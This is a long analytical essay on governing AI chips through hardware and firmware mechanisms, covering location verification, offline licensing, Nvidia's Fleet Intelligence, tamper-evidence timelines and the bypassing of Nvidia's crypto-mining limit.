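Gomes accepts that legacy chips will stay outside any hardware regime for years, but doesn't think this would make the regime fail. He argues that regulators only need to govern "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", because the ungoverned fraction will decline as new chips spread. He cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the end of leaded petrol. In both cases, regulators allowed old products for years while setting stricter standards for new ones.

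He is right that the fraction declines if growth continues and nearly all suppliers comply. But the ozone and lead precedents are weaker than they look. Ozone damage and lead pollution accumulate from millions of small sources, so reducing the old sources' share of a roughly stable total reduces the harm. The total amount of AI computing isn't stable, and some AI risks have a threshold. A few thousand chips in one cluster can train a model that the same chips could not train if they were scattered among a thousand unconnected owners.

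His argument works for rules about the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site 33 months after a compliant chip's launch would be about 26 times the size of the largest at launch. A developer restricted to an old site would have fallen far behind, unless it could join many such sites. The argument also works for export conditions on future shipments.

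It fails for a fixed level of capability. A model strong enough to be dangerous stays dangerous after the leading companies have moved on to something stronger, and legacy chips can still train it. This is a problem for one of Gomes's own starting rules, which would have chips log every training run above a threshold set "well below frontier capability levels". Of the runs this rule covers, legacy chips could handle those just above the threshold for longest, without leaving a log.

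The argument is also of little help against people *running* dangerous models, even though his paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download. He notes that people can run smaller versions on consumer hardware, and that Qi and colleagues (2024) stripped a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Even putting the mechanism in every new data-centre chip would miss much of this activity.

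An agreement to slow or stop the build-up of AI computing would have to deal with existing chips directly, because in the model only growth reduces the legacy share. If governments capped chip production, the share would fall much more slowly, and if they halted production on the day the first compliant chip was ready, it would stay near 100% until the old chips wore out.

### Ways to shorten the wait

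The most direct way to retire chips without the mechanism is to replace them deliberately. If installed computing power doubles every 10 months, the chip industry ships as much in the 10 months after chips with the mechanism launch as the entire legacy stock contains. Operators could replace every old chip in that time if they gave up all growth, or in about 23 months if they used a quarter of new output for replacement. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* allows 3–5 years for the major data centres alone, which seems slow. At current growth, replacing the whole legacy stock in three years would take about 9% of new output.

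Replacing chips that lack the mechanism reduces their number only if someone destroys them. Otherwise, their owners will probably sell them. Epoch AI believes that some new clusters already contain second-hand GPUs, and a buyer trying to avoid the mechanism would want the old chips.

A government could buy the chips back instead. Epoch AI assumes that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, so an H100 that cost $25,000 new would cost about $12,500 after two years and $4,200 after five. At $12,500 each, 15 million H100s would cost about $190 billion. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because the real stock is a mix of chips, many of them cheaper for the same computing power. Waiting lowers the price of each chip but leaves the chips in use during the years when they are most capable. A buy-back is also voluntary, so anyone planning to evade the rules would keep their chips.

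Governments could also require the largest data centres to replace their legacy chips first. This would cover the sites best suited to frontier training, and a few governments could do much of it through domestic law. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

Finding the rest would be harder. Epoch AI's dataset of known clusters covered only about 20% of Nvidia's sales, so inspectors would need sales records as well as a public list of large sites. Some chips are smuggled and wouldn't appear in honest records. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, more than twice the number that could reach the EU's threshold in 100 days.

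## How quickly can a firmware or software update add one?

A chip company could probably write and release a simple mechanism in one to six months, if its chips already have the security features the mechanism needs. Getting the update onto chips in use takes longer, because the owners have to install it and some of them have good reasons not to.

### From code to confirmed installation

An update starts with new code for one of the processors already in the server. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10–40 small programmable cores, and some of them run a management processor with access to everything on the chip. Modern network cards also have programmable processors.

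Engineers then test the code on every type of chip and server that will run it. A bug could halt a customer's work, and a security flaw could let an owner switch the mechanism off. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, warns that owners can keep using a flawed release indefinitely by not updating it, because rollback protection only stops them from returning to older versions. Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency and then accidentally published a developer driver that removed the limit on one model.

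The manufacturer signs the finished release with its private key. Only the manufacturer can do this, and it takes almost no time. The factory can load the release onto new chips before they ship. For chips in use, the operator downloads the release, takes servers out of service a batch at a time, installs the code and restarts them. The operator also has to raise the stored version number, or the chips will still be able to run the old firmware.

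Finally, the chip confirms the update by attestation. Petrie wants the signed statement to include the stored version number as well as the firmware the chip is running. Otherwise an owner could install the update, obtain the statement and then go back to the old firmware.

The informal 2026 estimate for a firmware or software change is a few weeks, or realistically one to two months, compared with more than two years for a change to the die. A company can make such a change at almost any point in production. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to decide what the code should check, get outside security reviews, set up the servers that send location challenges or issue licences, and install the update on the millions of chips that customers already own.

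Estimates are longer when they include more of these steps. For a licensing update, Petrie allows three months for a proof of concept, six months for a more robust version and, in the best case, a year to reach both new and previously sold chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that switching on location checks could take as little as six months.

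### Checking location by timing a reply

Location verification by delay needs fairly little new code, because it relies on a physical limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. In general:

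maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

| Round trip | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The fibre figure is tighter, but unlike the vacuum figure, it holds only if the owner has no connection faster than fibre. Microwave links send signals through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a chain of them could make a chip 1,400 kilometres away appear to be within 1,000.

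Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The chip should be able to answer within a few milliseconds. If someone smuggles it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, an answer would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and at least 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip would therefore fail a rule that requires an answer within 5 milliseconds.

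Delaying a chip's replies can hide that it is in Shenzhen, but can't make it appear to be in Johor. A slow reply is therefore no evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Regulators should instead ask owners to show that their chips are close to an approved site, and treat slow replies and silence as failed checks.

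Chips with honest owners sometimes reply slowly too. A server can allow for network congestion by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. The chip also takes time to sign its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance over fibre. The server could subtract a typical signing time, but then an owner who sped up the signing could make the chip look closer than it is.

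Using several landmarks helps locate a chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that combine several distance estimates, sometimes with records of past delays, to find its most likely location. But an owner could shift the result by adding delay on only some routes, so the most likely location is less trustworthy than the maximum distances. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that an attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the times directly.

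Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports that the method placed an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, to within 79 kilometres in an area with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 kilometres, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Near a border, even 79 kilometres may be too coarse. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about one millisecond to show that it isn't across the border.

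The servers aren't expensive. IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100–500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. It estimates that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million. Researchers have already built a basic prototype for the H100. According to Transformer, the prototype used servers rented from Google, so a new network may not be necessary.

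A more private version, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is still a proposal. The chip would measure its own distance from the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and then sign a limited claim, such as that it is in an allowed area. The owner wouldn't have to reveal even a rough location. The chip would need an internal clock and measuring code that the owner can't alter, whereas the usual version needs only a chip that can reliably prove its identity.

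### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best real example of how quickly a location check can spread by software. In December 2025, sources said Nvidia had built an optional location feature and had been demonstrating it privately for some months, TRT World reported. Customers would install it as a software update. It would use the confidential-computing features of recent GPUs and time their communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell first and was exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

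NVIDIA (2026) announced on 11 May that Fleet Intelligence was generally available. An operator uses standard Linux tools to install a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends data such as power use, temperature and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia published the agent's code so customers can inspect what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence also confirms firmware updates. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, it checks a GPU's signed statement against Nvidia's certificates and a list of reference values for approved firmware versions. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

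The service cannot disable a GPU or change how it runs. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling while it was optional, because operators could decline to use it.

That began to change in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

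On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that it will require the tool for neoclouds outside the US. These providers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers and gives Nvidia's figure for coverage so far, more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

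Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would check locations, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties either. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

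At least five months passed between the first private demonstrations and general availability, and nearly a year between the disclosure and the first reports of compulsory enrolment. No law forced Nvidia to hurry, so a government-mandated update could be faster. Still, one to two months looks optimistic for a finished service, even if that is enough time to write the code.

Fleet Intelligence's coverage is still very low. Even if all 100,000 GPUs it covers were Blackwells, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100, they would have supplied only about 1.5% of the January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The total has probably doubled since, which would put the share below 1%. For comparison, NVIDIA says one planned US government supercomputer, Solstice, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the company runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud.

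Worldwide coverage is a harsh way to judge a tool meant to counter smuggling, since most AI chips are in the US. About 18% of the computing power added since 2022 went to countries other than the US and China. If all the GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers were Blackwells in those countries, it would cover about 4% of the countries' computing power. The true figure must be lower because some of its users are American.

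### Licences delivered by firmware

A location check leaves the chip running whatever the result, whereas Petrie's firmware version of offline licensing stops an unlicensed chip from computing. Petrie wanted the simplest version that could reach existing chips within a year. It would work as follows:

1. The chip starts up, and secure boot checks its firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence, whose allowance is a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work).
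3. The firmware checks the licence's signature, chip identity number and serial number, and that the allowance is reasonable.
4. If there is no valid licence, the chip requests one and refuses to compute. If there is, the firmware records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. When the meter runs out, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware. An owner who replaced the key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature, so secure boot would reject the firmware.

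Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100, the licence would last just under a week.

The hardest part may be keeping a record of which licences the chip has used. If owners can rewrite that record, they can reuse one licence forever. Petrie suggests recording each licence in fuses, tiny elements that the chip can burn once and nobody can restore. But there may be only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence burns one fuse and lasts a week, 100 fuses would run out in less than two years. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for more than two and a half weeks. Restarts make the shortage worse,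 because a chip that powers off loses the rest of its current licence.

Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random request every time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but the owner has to message the regulator after every restart. That could be a nuisance in a large cluster, where faulty servers restart often.

Owners might also stockpile licences, so that a regulator's refusal to issue more would have no effect for months. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones. Several regulators could sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one private key to forge it.

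The licensing mechanism is still a proposal, though some of its parts exist. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers that the chip has the protected memory the design needs, but Nvidia has not published how much of it is available. No AI chip company appears to have announced such an update. Petrie acknowledges that the design would still be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

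### Records of what a chip computed

Petrie's licences limit how long a chip runs, but not what it does in that time. Software records made in trusted execution environments can provide evidence about the work itself. In EQTY Lab's approach, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, protected hardware keys in the server's CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data that the developer loads for training. The developer gives the detailed logs to an auditor, who uses the signatures to check that the software ran as claimed.

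Trusted execution environments are already on the market, but tools for recording whole training runs were still in development when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Nvidia's early version for GPUs worked on a single server with AMD or Intel processors. It did not yet work with Nvidia's own Grace CPU or across several servers, a serious limitation for frontier training, which needs many.

In the near term, auditors could read the logs themselves, but the developer would then have to show them how it builds its models. Automated checks would avoid this, but they are still a proposal. One option is a programming interface that refuses prohibited work. Another is a program that scans the code and usage data to identify the type of work. Developers could also make a narrow claim about a run and have the software test it. If the run passes, the temporary key signs a certificate, and the model's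 details stay private.

Signed records are hard to forge, but a developer can still do a training run without recording it. An auditor could compare the recorded work with the number of chips and hours available, but some chips are always idle or under repair, and the comparison would miss any chips the auditor didn't know about.

### Which chips would an update miss?

An update doesn't reach chips whose owners refuse to install it. Governments could compel owners to install licensing firmware. Petrie suggests they could instead make installation a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. The manufacturer could also withdraw the warranty from owners who refuse. Nvidia's partner scheme in Southeast Asia works similarly. These incentives are strong for a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but weak for smugglers, who usually have no future purchases to protect. Erich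 Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them to China and then disappears.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register that ties each chip to a location. An inspector could then investigate every chip that fails to report. Without the register, the inspector could not tell a smuggled chip that never enrols from a chip that nobody has unpacked yet.

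Disconnected chips are a problem mainly for location checks. A chip in a shipping container or warehouse can't answer a landmark server, so these checks can't detect a diversion on the way to the data centre. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet permanently for security. Offline licensing could still cover those machines, because the owner could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. Somebody would first have to bring the new firmware to the machines, though.

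Older chips may lack the hardware for attestation, which an update can't add. When Fleet Intelligence became generally available, its list of supported chips included Hopper, though without attestation, but not Ampere, one of the generations Nvidia was exploring in December 2025. Hopper's lack of attestation is probably due to Nvidia's software, since researchers had already used attestation in the prototype on the H100, a Hopper chip. Ampere predates Nvidia's confidential-computing features, so it may lack the necessary hardware.

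*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a partial solution for these chips. The method replaces the secret key with a physical fingerprint, a pattern of measurements that distinguishes one die from another, and combines it with timed replies. It worked on the V100, which is older than Ampere. The guarantees are weaker than with a built-in key, and the method is meant for cooperative hosts, so it could help an honest cloud company account for old chips but would do little against someone trying to hide them.

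The manufacturer may also refuse to sign an update. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Fleet Intelligence fits that position because it can't turn anything off. But Nvidia might well call offline licensing a kill switch, because a chip that doesn't get a new licence eventually stops working.

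Each of the other chip designers would have to write and sign its own update. Google and Amazon run most of their AI chips in their own data centres, so they could install an update quickly if they agreed to it. Huawei has little reason to sign one at the request of the US.

### Features that have to be in the chip already

A fast update relies on hardware designed years earlier. A chip takes two to three years to design, so Nvidia probably settled the H100's attestation features around 2020. The company promoted them for cloud privacy, but researchers could later use them for a location check without changing the chip. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key was already embedded in the processors.

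Chip companies can therefore give governments more options later by adding dormant features now. The most useful are modest: protected keys, a reliable clock, usage counters that the owner can't reset, and attestation that includes the stored firmware version. Spare fuses would also help, since about 520 of them would allow weekly licences for ten years if the chip rarely restarted. If chips shipped in 2028 had these features, a government that wanted licensing in 2031 could ask for an update instead of waiting for a new design.

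The ability to add rules by update makes chips harder to trust. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors for the US, according to TRT World, and Nvidia denies it. Publishing the design and code would help foreign buyers see what a feature does today, but not what the US might order Nvidia to sign in five years, so a buyer could reasonably see a dormant feature as a risk. Supporters of these mechanisms also worry, because the manufacturer could use an update to remove a rule.

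### Deciding what the code should check

The fastest updates have the simplest rules. A location check compares a delay with a limit, and a licence meter counts clock cycles. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

Many of the rules that governments might want require that distinction, and confirming that a developer kept dangerous data out of a model is even harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions whether trusted execution environments can reliably attest to the data a chip is processing, and how to keep the overhead of verification low enough for large clusters. A company can't set a release date for an update that depends on questions like these until they are answered and it knows what the code should do.

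Governments can start with a simple rule before they have the answers. Under Petrie's design, a later firmware release could add finer controls with almost no change to the licensing process. Petrie and Aarne suggest developing automated checks as ordinary software first, because outsiders can write and test it without the manufacturer's signature. The checks could then move to dedicated hardware, if that hardware receives the same information about the work.

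Every later version also has to be tested, signed and installed, and owners who prefer the old version can try to keep it. A licensing scheme could discourage this by issuing new licences only to chips that attest to running the latest firmware.

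## How much security does an update give compared with new hardware?

A firmware update can give a chip a new rule within months, but the rule is only as hard to break as the security hardware already in the chip. That hardware is probably good enough when the owner has little to gain from cheating. It is much less reliable against an owner who can open the server and spend months working on it, and it can't be counted on against a state.

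### Why the fast route is weaker

Firmware security depends on a chain of code, from the start-up code behind secure boot to the firmware that enforces a licence or answers a location check. A flaw early in the chain undermines everything after it. The manufacturer can fix flawed firmware with another update, but it usually can't fix the earliest start-up code, because chips tend to store that code in read-only memory.

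Most commercial security features guard against remote attackers. The owner of a governed chip has physical access to it, can measure it while it runs, and can afford to ruin a few chips while learning how to attack them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware off-switch at a single point of failure, so it proposes thousands of separate security circuits instead.

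Trusted execution environments have the same weakness, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes in discussing their use in blockchain systems. Their users have to assume that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody with physical access will attack. A Chinese buyer of American chips might not trust the manufacturer, and an American regulator might not trust the people with physical access to the chips.

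Physical attacks take work on each chip, unless attacking one chip reveals a secret that many others share. A software flaw is worse in this respect, because one person can find it and everyone else can download the exploit.

New hardware can have flaws too, and they last longer because nobody can patch a finished circuit, as *Flexible Hardware-based Security-aware Mechanisms and Architectures* stresses. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposed designs that scatter security circuits across a chip leave each circuit physically exposed, while those that put all enforcement in one enclosed processor create a single point of failure. It is probably most sensible to put the keys and physical protection in hardware and the rule itself in firmware, where engineers can correct it.

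### How long stronger protection takes

CNAS found in *Secure, Governable Chips* that AI chips already have much of what on-chip governance needs, and that the main technical challenge is protecting it from tampering. It estimated that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of work. The estimate covers tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together. (CNAS uses "tamper-proofing" for protection strong enough to make inspections less necessary.)

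*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a wider spread from the same report's table of threats and defences: months for firmware, and 4–8 years for full tamper-proofing. CNAS's own summary doesn't include the 4–8 years. If both ranges are right, the shorter one probably describes tamper-evidence or a first, imperfect version of tamper-proofing. On that reading, the three settings compare as follows, with an example of each:

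| Setting | Example | Protection needed | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Cloud provider under domestic law | Existing security features with new firmware | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | Buyer who cheats in secret | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections | 18 months to 4 years |
| Openly adversarial | State that openly breaks an agreement | Tamper-proof hardware | 4–8 years |

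If the chip companies had started in late 2026, tamper-evident hardware would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030, and full tamper-proofing would be ready between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a CNAS estimate that wide deployment would take another four years, which is near the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for displacing older chips.

There has been some progress since CNAS published its estimate of 4–8 years in January 2024, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes about a year off that estimate, though it calls the adjustment very uncertain. Projects on flexHEG, the design with an auditable processor in a protective casing, received about $4 million in November 2024, and an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. But the essay found no active flexHEG projects when it appeared in early 2026.

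Even one year seems optimistic. CNAS's estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the work. If someone else built a prototype, engineers would still have to fit the protection to a commercial accelerator and have experts try to break it. The clearest progress has been in the easiest row of the table, with Nvidia releasing software that can report a chip's location.

### A cloud provider under domestic law

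If a law required cloud companies to report any customer who trains a model above a certain size, an established company would have little reason to attack its own chips to hide a customer's work. It could lose its other customers if it were caught, and any of its engineers might tell the regulator. A meter installed by a firmware update would be adequate in this case, and the regulator may not need one.

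Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that use signals such as power and network traffic to identify AI training. The classifiers were 95% accurate across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. For cooperative providers, the paper recommends adapting the usage counters that chips already have, although it rates this the weakest of three metering designs against a determined attacker.

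The company's motive to cheat depends on the rule. It loses little by reporting a customer, but a rule that stopped its own frontier training for six months could cost it billions of dollars. Petrie and Aarne include limits on what a developer may train in their proposals, so they had good reason to treat regulated companies as covert adversaries. A government could therefore rely on firmware for the reporting rule and still need inspections for the training limit, even at the same company.

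### A buyer who cheats in secret

Suppose a data-centre company in a third country buys 10,000 chips legally and promises not to let a banned customer train on them. It wants to keep buying chips, so it cheats only if it expects not to be caught. It might disable the mechanism on only some of the chips.

A firmware update alone is risky here. An ordinary server has no seal to break, so an inspector may see nothing wrong with a chip that someone has carefully altered. Tamper-evident hardware solves this problem, and inspectors don't have to open every server. If the buyer has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and every alteration leaves a visible trace, an inspector who checks *n* chips at random finds at least one with a probability of about:

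1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the buyer has altered 10% of the chips, checking 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding one. If it has altered only 1%, the inspector has to check about 300 for a similar chance. If traces of tampering are visible on the seal only half the time, checking 30 chips when 10% are altered gives a 79% chance.

Small-scale cheating is harder to catch but gains the buyer less. In this example, 1% is 100 chips, which is far too few for frontier training but still useful for running models.

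Inspections work only if the chips' owner can be found and lets inspectors in, which is why CNAS recommends tracking who owns data-centre chips. A seal therefore does little against a shell company that relabels its chips and disappears. A licence could still stop the chips from working, but the buyer in China who receives them can attack the licensing firmware without fear of an inspection. For exports with a high risk of diversion, the realistic options are to accept weak protection, wait for hardened chips or refuse the sale.

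### A state that openly breaks an agreement

In the hardest case, two rival states agree to limit AI training, and one later renounces the agreement and expels the inspectors. That state no longer cares about broken seals, and its experts may already have spent years studying the mechanism in secret.

A firmware licence could still have some effect. If each licence lasts a week and the licensing body stops issuing new ones, the chips stop working within about a week, unless the state has stockpiled licences or prepared a bypass. A state planning to break the agreement would probably prepare a bypass first. Its engineers could install a software bypass on every chip they control within days.

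Only new hardware, or a strong enough casing added to existing servers, would offer much protection against a state. Either one has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, and a successful attack on one chip must not make the next one easy to attack. No mechanism is certain to hold forever, so the goal is to slow the attack enough that other countries have time to respond.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, tamper-evidence, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states don't divert nuclear material. Accepting that standard would make an agreement possible years earlier, and it works against secret cheating. But the nuclear analogy is weaker once a state cheats openly. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 but didn't test its first nuclear device until October 2006. A state with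 a working data centre could start a forbidden training run on the day the inspectors leave.

The same paper finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Governments that want an agreement before hardened chips exist would have to compensate with frequent inspections, limits on how many chips each side holds, or a credible plan for responding to a breach.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

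Nvidia has already tried to restrict how people use its GPUs. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming GPUs during a shortage, mostly to earn Ethereum. Nvidia responded with "Lite Hash Rate" cards, which mined Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia said it wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

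Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* dates the limit to February 2021, but Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB* dates it to May. They are probably describing different versions, since TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that Nvidia introduced an improved limit after its own driver accidentally removed the first.

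By August 2021, the mining-software company NiceHash could restore cards to 70% of full speed, up from 50%, which raised a miner's income from each card by 40%. About a year after the launch, NiceHash restored full speed on all but two models, and the testing site Benchmark.pl confirmed this. Weeks later, NiceHash reached about 90% on those two, which had a newer version of the limit.

The mining limit lost much of its effect within months and nearly all of it in little more than a year, even though the attackers had far fewer resources than a state. Once NiceHash had a bypass, any miner could download it. These are good reasons to expect that a firmware rule won't last long if many owners want to remove it.

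The comparison has limits. Unlike a licence meter, Nvidia's rule had to distinguish mining from other work, so miners could disguise what they were doing. NiceHash also supplied its bypass through mining software, so the episode is weak evidence of how well signed firmware resists attack. And NiceHash could advertise its bypass, whereas a cloud company that advertised bypassing a legally required mechanism would be admitting to an offence.

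A year of partial protection was also more useful to Nvidia than it would be to most regulators, because Nvidia needed the limit only until Ethereum stopped relying on mining. Cibean noted in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that Ethereum would soon switch to a system that didn't need mining, which it did in September 2022. A rule on an AI chip may have to last for the chip's whole working life, which could be five years or more.

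### Is special hardware worth having?

Lennart Heim, who researches how to govern AI through computing power, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* that software can meet many of the aims people cite for these mechanisms, and that adopting them too early has drawbacks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a cloud reporting proposal by Janet Egan and Heim in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. This requires no change to the chips, and the provider doesn't look at the customer's data or code. The main gap is that a customer could split the work among several providers, which new chips wouldn't fix either unless someone combined the records.

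A rule made early may be out of date before the chip ships. The training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to the same paper. Over a design cycle of two and a half years, that is a 32-fold increase, so a limit that seemed high when engineers fixed it in the circuits could apply to ordinary work by the time customers received the chips. An early mandate could also commit the industry to a design with an undiscovered flaw, or push foreign buyers towards suppliers whose chips lack the mechanism.

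CSIS's *Trusted Chips* raises related doubts and says that proposals should take technical feasibility and companies' commercial incentives into account. It says on-chip security features aren't feasible for much of the 70–80% of the semiconductor market that includes sensors and power components, which lack the computing capacity and memory. That limit doesn't affect AI accelerators, but the point about incentives still applies to them. Customers might pay for protection against the theft of model weights, but if demand were strong, chip companies would probably have built more of it already.

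Supporters of hardware reply that its main value is international. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes international governance as the area where its design has its most distinctive advantages. A government can order a domestic cloud company to keep records, and can search its offices if the records look wrong. It has no such power over a rival state, so records from the rival's own software are worth little unless they are backed by something the rival can't alter. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore aimed for a mechanism that resists tampering even by states and has an open design that each side can audit.

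Hardware mechanisms may also be useful outside treaties. Eleven months after *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS (2024) argued that the alternative to export controls could be an intrusive surveillance regime that would harm the economy and democratic values. Hardware mechanisms might offer a better trade-off than export controls or surveillance.

Heim's caution seems right for most domestic rules but much less persuasive for agreements between rivals. It also applies more strongly to putting a particular rule in silicon than to adding protected keys and tamper-evidence, which would be useful under many different rules. These features still cost money and can have flaws, but they don't require anyone to guess the right training limit several years ahead.

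### When a weak mechanism is worse than none

A weak mechanism does harm if governments relax other safeguards because of it. CNAS wants export licences to take account of a device's security features, so that companies could sell better-protected chips to more places. This would give chip companies a strong reason to invest in security, but overrating a mechanism would let more chips reach buyers that export controls are meant to exclude.

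In a hypothetical case, smugglers bring 10,000 chips a year into a country despite an export ban. The exporting government then lifts the ban and allows sales of 100,000 chips a year with a firmware licence, and smuggling stops. The country gets fewer uncontrolled chips than before only if the licence fails on less than 10% of those sold. Physical attacks on individual chips might stay below that level, but a software bypass could disable the licence on all 100,000.

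A broken mechanism can also mislead inspectors. With a copied attestation key, a machine in Johor could answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. The records would then show the chip in Johor, where it is supposed to be. Without the checks, the chip would be unaccounted for, and someone might look for it.

If a mechanism fails after chips have been sold in reliance on it, the chips are very hard to bring back under control, because their owners can refuse the update that would fix it.

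CNAS's plan reduces this danger by treating early licensing firmware as an extra precaution on exports that companies already plan, so a failure would leave the government no worse off. CNAS also recommends paying people to find vulnerabilities, beginning with a public prize for flaws in today's AI chips. A successful attack would be a clear warning against relying on the mechanism, but an unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence that it works, because a state that found a flaw would have more to gain by keeping it secret.

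## Can hardware be added to servers already installed?

Yes, inspectors could quickly seal a rack or clip a probe onto a power cable without waiting for a new chip. A complete system that checks detailed rules and resists tampering would probably take two to four years from the start of a well-funded programme, and longer if it proves hard to fit to commercial servers. Nobody appears to have put such a system into a working data centre yet.

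### How flexHEG checks a rule

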